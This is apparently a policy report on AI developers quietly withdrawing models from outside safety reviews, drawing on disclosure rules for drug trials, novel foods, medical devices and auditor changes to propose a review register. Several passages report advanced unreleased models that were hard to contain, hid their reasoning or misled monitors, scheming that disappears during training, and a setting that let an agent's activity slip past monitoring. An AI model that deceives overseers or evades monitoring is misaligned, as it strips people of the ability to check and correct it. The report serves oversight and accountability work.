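Withdrawing a model offers little protection from officials who have already seen the early finding, because they could order a shutdown whether or not the company finished the review. A company that fears such an order therefore has more reason to avoid government reviewers from the start than to leave partway through. As with Mythos 5.1, there would then be no British or American report, and the public could not tell who made the decision.

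Stock market rules could instead lead developers to disclose failed reviews, as they seem to have led drug companies to disclose refuse-to-file letters. Anthropic has now gone public, so it may have to tell investors about a failed review if the result would seriously affect its business. But investors would mainly need to know about the lost sales, which the company might be able to explain without describing the safety problem.

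### Models that stay inside the company

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said some models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Researchers said the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to the people monitoring them.

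This is strong evidence that unfavourable tests have led developers to hold models back. It isn't evidence of strategic withdrawal, because the tests Mills describes were internal. The public still doesn't know which models failed, how badly, or what the companies are using them for.

Some employees think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

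A developer can still get some value from a model it shelves. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of others. The earlier example assumed that Heron was worth nothing to its developer unless the company launched it. If the company's engineers can use Heron for valuable research, shelving it after a bad finding becomes more attractive.

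The number of people who spoke to Mills also suggests that large secrets at these companies are hard to keep. Many of them feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and that fear would also motivate someone to report a hidden withdrawal. But they described a general problem that hundreds of colleagues might know about. Only a few employees would know why the company ended a particular review, so anyone who leaked the reason would be much easier to identify.

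## Which rules in other fields stop unfavourable results from disappearing?

A company can choose which results to reveal only while outsiders don't know which tests it ran. Regulators in other fields have tried to remove that choice by making companies report a test before they know its result, or disclose when they switch reviewers. The earlier a company must report, the less it knows about what it might want to hide. Enforcement matters at least as much as timing. American officials can fine researchers $10,000 a day for missing trial results but almost never do, while a European food rule that only delays applications has stopped 30 applications.

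### What doctors couldn't see about antidepressants

Drug companies have long had to tell the FDA in advance about every trial they intend to use in an application for approval, and how they will measure the result. So the FDA knew about the trials that went badly, but doctors relied mostly on medical journals.

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared FDA reviews with journal articles for 12 antidepressants that the agency approved between 1987 and 2004. They gathered the reviews of 74 trials with 12,564 patients and looked for an article about each trial, writing to the manufacturer if they found none. For the eight older drugs, they needed paper copies of the reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

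| The FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared to favour the drug. By the FDA's count, 38 of all 74 trials (51%) did. The average benefit over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the published articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the articles overstated it by about a third. They overstated it for every one of the 12 drugs, by between 11% and 69%.

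Some of the distortion came from published trials. In 11 articles, researchers highlighted a favourable result that wasn't the trial's original main measure, and in nine of those they left out the result for the original measure.

Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They also studied only approved drugs, so their figures leave out trials of drugs that weren't approved. But the figures are good evidence that a regulator's private knowledge doesn't protect people outside the agency. If Heron's reviewers kept their early finding to themselves, its customers would be in the same position as those doctors.

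### Registration before the first patient

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members run several leading journals, announced that those journals would consider a trial for publication only if its sponsor had entered it in a public register before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began recruiting from July 2005, and trials already under way had until September 2005 to register.

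Refusing to publish unregistered trials works because registration has to happen before the trial starts. At that point the company hopes for a good result and wants to be able to publish it, so it registers. If the trial then fails, anyone can already see that it took place. The refusal would not deter a company that already had a failed trial and wanted to bury it.

Sponsors responded quickly, and the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register, rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October 2005. But editors were less strict than they had promised. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Mathieu and colleagues (2009) checked 323 published trials and found that researchers had properly registered fewer than half of them. In almost a third of the properly registered trials, the main outcome in the article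 differed from the one in the register. Mathieu and colleagues could use the register to find these problems without freedom of information requests.

Registration seems to have made published results less favourable. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Advance registration became standard for these trials in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Registration may explain only part of this drop, because ordinary care for heart patients also improved, making it harder for a new treatment to show an advantage.

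A 2022 repeat of the antidepressant comparison, covering four newer drugs, also found an improvement. Researchers had accurately published nearly half of the trials with negative results, compared with three of 36 in the original study. The rest were still missing or misreported, although by then a determined reader could usually find out that the trials existed.

### Fines for missing trial results

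Congress made registration a legal duty in 2007, and for many trials it also required the results. The law covers most trials of drugs and devices that the FDA regulates, but not the earliest safety trials of drugs or small feasibility studies of devices. Sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and generally post the results within a year of completing it. A regulation that took effect in January 2017 extended the duty to report results to products that the FDA hasn't approved. Without that change, a company whose drug failed could have kept the trial results out of the register for good. The law effectively came into force only for trials whose results were due after January 2018, according to the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*

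The regulation also lets a company still seeking approval delay posting its trial results, but if the company withdraws its application and doesn't resubmit it within 210 days, it must post them within the next 30. Either way, the delay can't exceed two years. So the trial results should still appear, even though the FDA may keep the withdrawn application secret.

The FDA (2026) calculated that sponsors had submitted no results for 29.6% of the clinical trials whose results the law very likely requires them to report. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, although some recipients may have submitted results that hadn't yet passed a quality check.

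Beyond reminders, the FDA can send a Pre-Notice, then a public Notice of Noncompliance, and can seek a fine if the sponsor hasn't fixed the problem within 30 days of the Notice. The maximum is $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, so a sponsor that ignored a Notice for a year could owe more than $3 million. But the agency issued its first public Notice only in 2021, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* (2026). Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, counted 232 Pre-Notices since 2013 and eight Notices by April 2026. The FDA's public table of those eight cases, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, lists no fines. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reports two more letters in October, to the drug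 companies Duchesnay and Addex.

The few Notices issued seem to work. UAEM, a campaign group for access to medicines, described them as highly successful in getting sponsors to comply. It also asked the FDA to publish the Pre-Notices, arguing that publicity could make enforcement more effective, according to FDA's *UAEM Citizen Petition Response* (2024). The main weakness is therefore that officials rarely go beyond a private warning.

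Trial results can go missing because sponsors are disorganised, not only because they are hiding bad news. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". Wicks and Clissold, who are lawyers in this field, say that in their experience most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover or confusion about who was responsible. French figures partly support them. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that private sponsors had posted results within three years for 69% of the trials they completed in France in 2021, compared with 21% for public sponsors. Universities and hospitals have less commercial reason than drug companies to hide a failure, so disorganisation probably explains much of their failure to report.

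### Notifying food studies before they start

European food law applies a similar idea to the laboratory studies that support an application. A company needs authorisation to sell a "novel food", which is one that people in the EU didn't eat to a significant degree before May 1997. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses whether the food is safe.

Since March 2021, Article 32b of the EU's general food law (Regulation 178/2002) has required companies to notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) of each study they commission or carry out to support an application. The company must give the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the start and planned completion dates. Laboratories in the EU must separately notify EFSA of the same study and name the company that commissioned it, so a company can't easily hide a study by not reporting it.

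When the application arrives, EFSA compares it with the list of studies the company notified. Suppose a company notified three toxicity studies of a new protein but included only two in its application. The application is invalid unless the company can justify leaving out the third. The company can resubmit it with all three studies, but officials won't start checking it for another six months. If EFSA notices the gap only during its safety assessment, it pauses the assessment until six months after the company supplies the missing data. The company must also justify withdrawing any study from the database, according to EFSA's *Webinar on Novel Food Applications* (2023).

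The company has to explain the missing study before it can get what it applied for. Officials don't have to prove that the study was unfavourable or that the company meant to hide it.

Officials have used this power often. Le Bloch, Rouault and colleagues (2025) found in *The novel food evaluation process delays access to food innovation* that EFSA had rejected 30 novel-food applications under Article 32b by October 2024. It rejected 28 at the intake check, before any scientific assessment, and rejections came an average of 297 days after EFSA received the application. By comparison, EFSA had published only 12 negative opinions after fully assessing novel-food applications submitted since 2018.

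These 30 rejections are poor evidence that companies were hiding results. In the first ten, according to Meat.Milk's *EFSA has rejected a large number of applications for authorizations* (2023), six companies had notified studies late, three had failed to notify one or more, and one had made several mistakes, including leaving a notified study out of its application. Gosalbez (2024) later attributed 81% of non-compliant cases to late notification, 12% to no notification and 7% to other causes. So only a few companies can have notified a study and then left it out, as one would expect a company with a bad result to do. Perhaps few companies wanted to hide a study, or they knew that EFSA would notice.

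Many companies didn't know which studies the rule covered. Almagro and Gosálbez, who work for a consultancy, reported in *Novel Foods* (2023) that over 60% of rejections had involved tests of a food's composition or physical and chemical properties. EFSA exempted those tests in 2023, along with studies that only check whether a measuring method works. It still doesn't accept ignorance of the rule as an excuse.

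Companies still made mistakes. By October 2024, EFSA had rejected 10 of the 39 applications submitted in 2022 and 7 of the 34 submitted in 2023, and some of the 2023 applications may not yet have been checked. Le Bloch and colleagues, who also work for a consultancy, argue that the whole authorisation process may be burdensome enough to discourage applicants. A regulator that wants to catch hidden results without rejecting so many careless companies would need, from the first day, a clear list of what to report.

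The largest gap in Article 32b is for products that companies abandon. EFSA publishes the notified studies only if the company applies. A company that gets a bad result and drops the product can keep the study secret, much as Heron's developer could if it shelved the model. An applicant can also withdraw after learning that EFSA intends to publish information it wanted to keep confidential. If it does so before the confidentiality decision is final, EFSA may not publish that information.

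The sanction would also be much weaker in a voluntary system. A food company can't sell its product without authorisation, so a six-month delay costs it revenue. If Heron's developer had its application ruled invalid, it could launch without a review.

### Changing the certifier of a medical device

Manufacturers of higher-risk medical devices in Europe need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to check whether products meet legal requirements. Most notified bodies are private, and manufacturers choose and pay them. A manufacturer that received an unfavourable assessment from one could therefore apply to another.

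The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, makes it difficult for a manufacturer to withdraw a device from review in secret. Article 53, reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, forbids manufacturers to apply for the same assessment to two notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices, at once. If a manufacturer withdraws its application before the decision, the notified body must tell all the others through an electronic system. When the manufacturer applies elsewhere, it must declare the withdrawal and provide information about any earlier refusal. The new notified body can ask for more information before it decides.

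Article 53 is close to what a rule against reviewer shopping would need, because it covers applications that end without a decision and doesn't depend only on the manufacturer's honesty. Its effect is still hard to judge because the relevant part of Eudamed, the EU's database for medical devices, became compulsory only in May 2026. Regulators and, where appropriate, notified bodies can see the withdrawals in Eudamed, but patients and hospitals have no general right to see them.

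A manufacturer can still sound out several notified bodies before it formally applies to one, since Article 53 covers only applications.

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent rule. Under Article 45, a notified body must tell other notified bodies about certificates and approvals that it has refused, suspended or withdrawn, but this doesn't cover applications that a provider withdraws. Notified bodies must also share relevant information about negative assessment results with others that do similar work, but if a provider withdraws before the assessment is finished, there may be no result to share.

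Annex VII of the AI Act comes closer to requiring providers to report a withdrawn application. The provider must declare in writing that it hasn't lodged the same application with any other notified body. Read literally, that covers an application the provider has since withdrawn, so a provider switching notified bodies couldn't honestly sign the declaration. But the EU uses the same wording in its standard template for product laws, where it seems mainly meant to prevent simultaneous applications. A provider that had changed its system slightly could also argue that its application was a different one. The Act contains no express duty to report a withdrawn application, and it is uncertain how much the declaration would reveal.

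None of this would affect Heron, because notified bodies under the AI Act check certain high-risk systems, mainly in biometrics, not general-purpose models. AI inside a medical device goes through the device procedure instead. A company selling software that finds tumours in scans would have to declare any application it had withdrawn from another notified body, but a company selling facial recognition might not have to.

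### Changing auditors

Accountants call reviewer shopping "opinion shopping". A company whose shares trade in the United States must have an outside auditor check its accounts, but it can dismiss an auditor who objects to them. Investors would have reason to worry about such a dismissal, so the company must disclose the change within four business days in a public filing (Form 8-K, Item 4.01).

A company that changes auditors has to state whether the old auditor resigned or was dismissed, and whether either of that auditor's last two reports on the accounts was unfavourable or qualified. It must also describe any serious disagreement they had in that period, even if they later settled it. If the company had already asked the new auditor how to treat a particular transaction, or what opinion it might give, it may have to disclose that too. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which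 regulates American stock markets, strengthened these requirements in 1988 to expose opinion shopping.

The company must then ask its former auditor for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account, and must file the letter publicly. A company that invents a harmless reason for the change therefore risks being contradicted in public by an auditor who knows what happened. EMA provides a similar check on the letters drug companies send when they withdraw an application, because it publishes its own view.

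Investors can react strongly to these filings. In October 2024, Super Micro Computer, which makes AI servers, announced that Ernst & Young had resigned as its auditor. The filing quoted the firm as saying it was unwilling to be associated with the accounts management had prepared, and the shares fell by about a third that day. A committee set up by the company's board later reported no evidence of misconduct, and a new auditor approved the accounts in February 2025, although it found weaknesses in the company's financial controls. Like a withdrawn food notice, the resignation was a good reason to ask questions but not proof of a problem.

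Research on whether disclosure prevents opinion shopping is mixed. *Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching* (Chow and Rice, 1982) found that American companies changed auditors more often after an unfavourable opinion, but were no more likely than other companies to get a clean one afterwards. *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) compared the opinions British companies received with those they would probably have received had they made the opposite choice about changing auditors, and concluded that their choices helped them avoid unfavourable opinions. Neither study compares companies with and without a disclosure rule, so neither can isolate the rule's effect.

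The easiest way for a company to get around Item 4.01 is to disclose very little. It must answer the listed questions, but it doesn't have to explain why it changed auditors. If it dismisses an auditor before a concern becomes a disagreement, it may truthfully report that there was no disagreement. An AI developer could similarly withdraw from a review after a worrying conversation but before anyone had written down a finding.

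### Which features made the difference

The table compares the rules on the features that seem to matter most.

| Rule | When the company must report | What the public sees automatically | Sanction | How often someone applies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal editors' rule | Before the first patient | The trial and its planned main outcome | Journals refuse the article | Unevenly |
| US trial law | Soon after the first patient, and again after the trial | The trial, and its results if the sponsor posts them | Fines of up to $10,000 a day | At least ten public Notices since 2021, but no fine in the first eight cases |
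| EU food-study rule | Before the study starts | The studies, if the company applies | Invalid application and a six-month delay | 30 novel-food rejections by October 2024 |
| EU device rule | On withdrawal, and at the next application | Nothing | The next notified body can refuse a certificate | Not known |
| US auditor rule | Within four business days of the change | The change, any disagreements and the former auditor's letter | SEC enforcement and loss of investors' trust | No comparable count |

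Early registration has the best evidence behind it. A sponsor that registers a trial before it starts can't later hide that the trial existed, even if it never posts the results. The device and auditor rules apply only once a company has decided to leave, which may be too late to reveal a warning sign that nobody has recorded. A second account from the notified body or the former auditor partly makes up for this.

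Regulators also need to publish results without being asked. The FDA had complete data on the antidepressant trials for years, but doctors gained little until researchers collected the agency's reviews and compared them with the journal articles. EFSA's list has the same weakness for abandoned products, and so does Eudamed for withdrawn devices.

The size of the sanction matters less than who has to act. To fine a sponsor, the FDA has to investigate, send warnings and open a case, and it has thousands of overdue trials to choose from. EFSA already has the company's application, and the company gets nothing until it fills any unexplained gap. Journal editors are in a similar position when a researcher sends them an article, because the researcher, like the company, needs something from the body that enforces the rule.

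## How could a disclosure rule for AI evaluations work without emptying the review?

Researchers have proposed most parts of a disclosure rule for AI evaluations, though mainly to make reports more useful rather than to stop developers from leaving a review. The rule described here combines those parts with features of the drug, food and auditing rules. None of the researchers has proposed this combination, and its time limits are illustrative.

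### What researchers have proposed

Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of public disclosure for embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. At the first level, the public is told nothing. At the second, the evaluator announces that a review took place and names the developer and the review's purpose and dates. The third level is a summary report, which adds the main findings, the access the evaluator had and the limits of the work. The fourth is a detailed report, which adds the methods and the evidence.

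They also discuss an exit clause, under which the developer could block publication of the findings but the purpose and dates of the review would still be made public. This would prevent the silent withdrawal that METR's pilot allowed. A recent investigation at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, required a similar minimum disclosure. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the agreed description of the review's scope and terms. However, readers may take the existence of a review as a good sign, even though the developer may have used the clause because the findings were bad.

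*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting checklist drawn from 52 papers on AI evaluation. It covers whether anyone ran the test on earlier versions of the model without reporting it, who received the results and when, and what legal or strategic constraints kept results unpublished. The project's public website shows which details are missing but doesn't penalise anyone. None of the 635 benchmarks on the site had a link to a plan registered in advance. These are mostly public benchmarks, not safety institutes' private tests, but the result suggests that such details may go unreported when disclosure is optional.

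*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that companies rarely reported both what a model could do without safeguards and how well the safeguards worked. The paper recommends that companies publish at least whether a model crosses set danger thresholds. Where full results are too sensitive to publish, companies would give them to safety institutes, which would write public summaries.

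### Registering a review before it starts

Under the combined rule, the developer and the reviewer file a joint entry in a register before the reviewer gets access to the model. The public part lists both of them, the date, and the areas the tests will cover. The model's name stays sealed because launch plans are commercially sensitive. Large developers release models so often that competitors would learn little from hearing that one is in testing.

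The sealed part contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the checkpoint, made with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters (64 with the widely used SHA-256). Changing a single number in the file produces an unrelated string, so an auditor with access to the company's files can later run the same function and confirm which version the developer registered. Nobody, including a thief who broke into the register, could feasibly reconstruct the model from the fingerprint.

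The fingerprint should also cover the settings of safeguards outside the model, such as software that monitors conversations. Otherwise, two products with the same checkpoint but very different safeguards would have the same fingerprint.

The reviewer fingerprints its test plan in the same way. The developer can't read the plan and train the model to pass, but the reviewer can later prove what it meant to test. The reviewer should add a long random string to the plan before fingerprinting it. Otherwise, someone could guess likely plans, fingerprint each one and look for a match.

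Many reviewers query a model over the internet without having its file, so they must rely on the developer to report the fingerprint correctly until an auditor checks it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told the European Commission that outside evaluators typically have only this kind of access. A fingerprint also can't show that two versions are related. Even compressing a model to run more cheaply changes the whole fingerprint, so the entry must name the earlier checkpoint the model came from.

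Test results from earlier versions of a model are useful even when nobody is cheating. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal, can increase during training and then stop being visible, so tests of the final version alone could miss it.

More people support registering plans in advance than do it. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, two of whom work at the Commission's AI Office, set out a protocol for it in *PREP-Eval*. According to a Manifund fundraising page for a tool that would make such commitments checkable, NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on benchmark tests compares setting criteria in advance to preregistration in science, but adoption of the checking tools is close to zero. The rule therefore can't rely on developers to register simply because it is good practice.

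### When leaving goes on the record

The rule needs a set point after which leaving counts as a withdrawal. If that point came after the early finding, a developer could read a negative finding and then leave, as some patent applicants can. If it came at registration, a developer that had only changed its schedule would appear to be avoiding review. A reasonable compromise is the moment the reviewer runs its first test. Until then, the developer can cancel, and the entry shows a cancellation before testing.

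Developers could try to avoid a disclosure rule by asking for an informal evaluation first, as food companies do when they consult the FDA without submitting a notice. The rule should therefore cover any outside test of an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards, whatever the parties call it.

A developer could also stop cooperating without formally withdrawing. If 30 days pass without the developer answering the reviewer or restoring access, the register lists the review as withdrawn. Delays the reviewer causes, such as AISI's pause of its highest-risk cyber tests, don't count toward the 30 days.

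### The developer's notice and the reviewer's reply

The developer has five working days after leaving the review to file a dated notice giving its reason, such as cost, a technical fault, a newer model or disagreement with the reviewer. The developer must also state whether it had received an early finding before it left. The reviewer then has ten working days to reply, much as an auditor does when an American company replaces it.

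In its reply, the reviewer should answer fixed questions: whether it had told the developer about a problem that remained unresolved, in which area, how sure it was, and whether it knows of anything that contradicts the developer's reason. A reviewer that hopes to test the company's next model would be tempted to write something bland if it could choose its own wording. The access agreement must also be in place before testing starts and permit the reply, since METR could hardly have given one on the terms it accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol.

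Some evaluators already insist on publishing their own findings. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, releases its assessment alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

The reply also protects developers that withdraw for ordinary reasons, such as running out of money, from the suspicion aimed at those that withdraw to avoid a bad result. In the earlier example of 100 submitted models, 58% of the withdrawn ones were hazardous. If the reviewer also states whether its early tests had found a problem, readers can separate the withdrawn models with an early finding, 67% of which were hazardous, from those without one, 5% of which were hazardous. That 5% is the same as the share among models that stayed in review.

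In that example, a third of the models withdrawn after an early finding were safe, so the rule must also allow for mistaken findings. Early tests can be small, and even 100 questions leave a lot of uncertainty. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that scores 83%, with a plausible range of 74% to 89%. Results also vary between testers. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold.

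The developer should therefore be able to add a short rebuttal or ask another reviewer to repeat the test. If the first reviewer was wrong, it corrects the entry but leaves the original visible with its date. SecureBio publishes corrections to its reports, and the EvalEval Coalition, which runs the Evaluation Cards website, keeps a record of changes. Deleting the original would be kinder to the developer but would give developers a reason to press reviewers for deletions.

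### Telling the next reviewer

When a developer goes to another reviewer, it must declare every registered review of the checkpoint and its predecessors. The new reviewer compares the declaration with the register, including the sealed entries, and can ask the earlier reviewer for its findings in confidence.

ISED suggests that testers could securely send details of jailbreaks to trusted bodies, including members of the international Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES Network). These include the EU's AI Office and government bodies in Canada, France and Singapore. The AAIMES Network (2026) already publishes joint guidance on how to choose, design and run evaluations, so it would be a natural channel for these details. Private evaluators would need to accept the same confidentiality terms to receive them.

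A new reviewer that knows about an earlier failure might look for the same fault and neglect others, or treat a weak result as confirmation. To reduce this risk, the reviewer could record a digital fingerprint of its test plan before opening the earlier findings, then add tests if the findings reveal something the plan missed.

CAISI still couldn't send the results of classified tests to a private evaluator without clearance. The evaluator could at least learn from the register that CAISI had tested the model, if the American government agreed to take part.

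### What the public reads, and when

The reviewer would publish a summary on the day the developer releases the model, or 180 days after a withdrawal if the developer hasn't released it by then. The 180 days would give the developer time to fix a fault and let some commercial secrets lose their value. The FDA's typical delay of almost three years in publishing refuse-to-file letters would be far too long for AI models.

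An abandoned review should get the same kind of summary as a finished one. Otherwise, a developer could get a less detailed report by withdrawing, as drug companies can in Europe.

Each summary should give results with and without safeguards, as Bowen and colleagues recommend, and say which planned tests the reviewer didn't finish. For chemical and biological tests, reviewers could use *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard whose developers consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The developer could remove sensitive details but not an unfavourable conclusion.

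Customers don't need to know how testers got past Heron's safeguards, so a public summary can leave that out. Developers will object that publication helps attackers, and publishing those methods would, but a summary could read: "Without safeguards, the model found and exploited unknown software flaws. Testers got past the safeguards within hours. The review ended before they could test a repair." ISED recommends a similar separation, in which the public gets enough to understand a result, trusted bodies can receive more sensitive material, and the developer may need the vulnerabilities themselves.

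Attackers can learn from even the short version that Heron is worth their time. This adds some risk, but probably not much, because skilled attackers probe every major model anyway and OpenAI has already disclosed similar findings about GPT-5.6. If the reviewer thinks that naming the area would create unusual danger, it could withhold that line for 30 days while the register shows that something is missing. The reviewer should make that decision because the developer has an incentive to call every bad result too dangerous to publish.

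### Models that stay inside the company

A rule triggered by a public launch would miss a model that only the company's staff use. The combined rule therefore treats a model's first use in the company's own work as a kind of release. If Heron starts writing the company's code, the developer must report this to the register within five working days, and the public entry changes to "in internal use". The reviewer sends officials its full findings at once, but the public summary still appears 180 days after the withdrawal.

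Outsiders can't see when such use begins. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work inside companies continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and investigate after serious incidents or important changes, such as a large gain in capability or new permissions for AI agents. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised them ongoing access. With that access, an evaluator could compare the register with the models the company's engineers run.

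METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic suggests that embedded evaluators can find problems outsiders would miss. The evaluator found that changing one setting made an AI agent's activity appear to come from a different source, so the company's monitoring did not cover it at all. A developer could still hide a model from an embedded evaluator, but its own engineers would have to take part in the deception.

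### Heron under the rule

Suppose Heron's developer registers the review on day 0 and gives the reviewer access a week later. The table shows what happens after the bad early finding if the developer withdraws the model four days later and claims its plans changed.

| Day | Event | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Registration | The company has an unreleased model in review, covering hacking, biology and deception |
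| 7 | First test | Leaving now counts as withdrawal |
| 28 | Early finding | Nothing new |
| 32 | Withdrawal | Nothing yet |
| 39 | Deadline for the company's notice | The company left after an early finding and gives a change of plans as its reason |
| 49 | Planned launch | If the launch goes ahead, the model's name and the reviewer's summary |
| 53 | Deadline for the reviewer's reply | An unresolved problem with hacking safeguards, of which the reviewer is highly confident |
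| 212 | Deadline for the summary if there is no launch | The main findings and the tests left unfinished |

The company could exploit these deadlines by launching on day 33, before anyone had published anything. The rule must therefore move every remaining deadline up to the launch date. The reviewer would have little time to write, but AISI already drafts its headline statements before it receives a model, so it could have most of the text ready.

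If the company shelves Heron, the public still learns in the spring or summer after the review that a model of this kind existed and why it worried the testers. This also warns other developers. If staff use Heron in the meantime, the entry also records that, provided the company reports it or an evaluator notices.

Under the rule, the company could still launch Heron, but customers would know about the finding on launch day. They would have to decide whether to connect Heron to their systems before the company had shown that a repair worked.

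### The five kinds of withdrawal under the rule

| What the developer does | What the register shows | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels the release and the review | The withdrawal, the reply and a summary after 180 days | Internal use that nobody reports |
| Releases without finishing the review | A summary on launch day, with the missing tests | Faults that only the missing tests would have found |
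| Replaces the checkpoint | Each registered version and its result | Versions tested only in-house, or a related model passed off as new |
| Narrows the review | The area removed and the date | An area the reviewer never planned to test |
| Moves to another reviewer | Both reviews, in order | Tests by a reviewer outside the scheme |

The rule works best against a developer that releases a model without finishing its review, because the release provides a clear date and a product to which the finding applies. It is less reliable when a developer replaces the checkpoint under review.

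Earlier attempts matter because a pass after a failure is weaker evidence of safety than a pass on the first try. Suppose a safe checkpoint passes a test 90% of the time and a dangerous one 20%, and an outsider initially considers the two equally likely. A pass on the first attempt raises the chance that the checkpoint is safe to 82%. If the checkpoint fails once and then passes without any important change, the chance is only 36%. A real repair could justify much more confidence, so the new entry should record what the developer changed, and the reviewer should try new attacks as well as the old ones.

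A developer that wants a clean record for its next model could claim that the model isn't a descendant of the failed one. Two models can share training data and methods without sharing a checkpoint, so some cases will be debatable. An auditor with access to training records could settle the clear ones.

Narrowing a review is easier to detect, as long as the original plan was broad enough. A case study by Bowen and colleagues shows how much dropping one test can hide. They tested four models on chemistry questions, then rewrote some of the questions as dangerous requests to see whether the models would comply. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with no more than 15%. In a review narrowed to the knowledge questions, the two models would have looked about equally risky. The compliance figures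 are rough because they rest on only 39 questions, but the gap is large.

The rule could require reviews of the most advanced models to cover at least biology, hacking and the model's ability to evade human control, so that developers couldn't leave out awkward areas at the start. If the reviewer left one out, it could publish the reason, such as a lack of qualified staff.

### Keeping developers in the review

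A developer that dislikes a disclosure rule can refuse outside tests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member companies use third-party assessments "where appropriate", and the companies mostly decide when that is. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found similarly flexible wording when they scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%. Developers that value this flexibility may leave a voluntary review if it starts to produce a public record.

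Mandatory submission would deal with the problem most directly. A legislature could require developers of the most advanced models to register and complete an outside review without giving the reviewer power to block the launch. Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should have to give government agencies access to their models, including versions without safeguards. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission evaluate models on its own initiative, and in March 2026 the Commission published draft rules for such proceedings. Illinois' SB 315 goes further in one respect by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The auditor could check whether the company had registered its reviews, though the audit would not replace testing the model.

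Compulsory testing has drawbacks. AISI's thorough tests take weeks of experts' time, so a law that covered too many models would lead to queues or superficial reviews. The law would also apply only within the legislature's jurisdiction, although a major developer would find it hard to avoid a rule covering every model sold in a large market. A law that required registration and testing, but not permission to launch, would differ from licensing, though in the United States it would probably still need an act of Congress.

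Governments could act sooner as customers, by refusing to buy an advanced model unless its developer had registered a review and kept the entry up to date. Like EFSA, they would control something the developer wants.

Punishing withdrawals can discourage developers from submitting models for review. In the earlier example, where launching without any review was worth 60 and a visible withdrawal left 40, the developer submitted if its chance of a good finding was above 33%. If buyers also punished the withdrawal, cutting 40 to 20, the developer would need a chance above 50%. It is therefore better for buyers to require an honest entry rather than a clean one, and to judge unresolved findings for themselves. Many large customers buy from several developers, so a few banks and hospitals could strengthen the effect by copying the government's condition.

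Liability could help too, but it could easily backfire. If courts treated an early finding as proof that a developer knew about a danger, its lawyers might advise against outside tests. Charnock and colleagues note that documents a company shares with evaluators may become subject to compelled disclosure. A better law would treat skipping or abandoning a review without a good reason as evidence of carelessness, and credit a developer that finished one and acted on the result. It shouldn't give complete immunity, because a company could then use a weak review to shield itself from liability.

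A smaller step is possible in California without a new law. SB 53's fines also apply when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework, so if a company wrote the registration rule into its framework, officials could enforce what had been a voluntary promise. Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification, so a company might later remove the promise.

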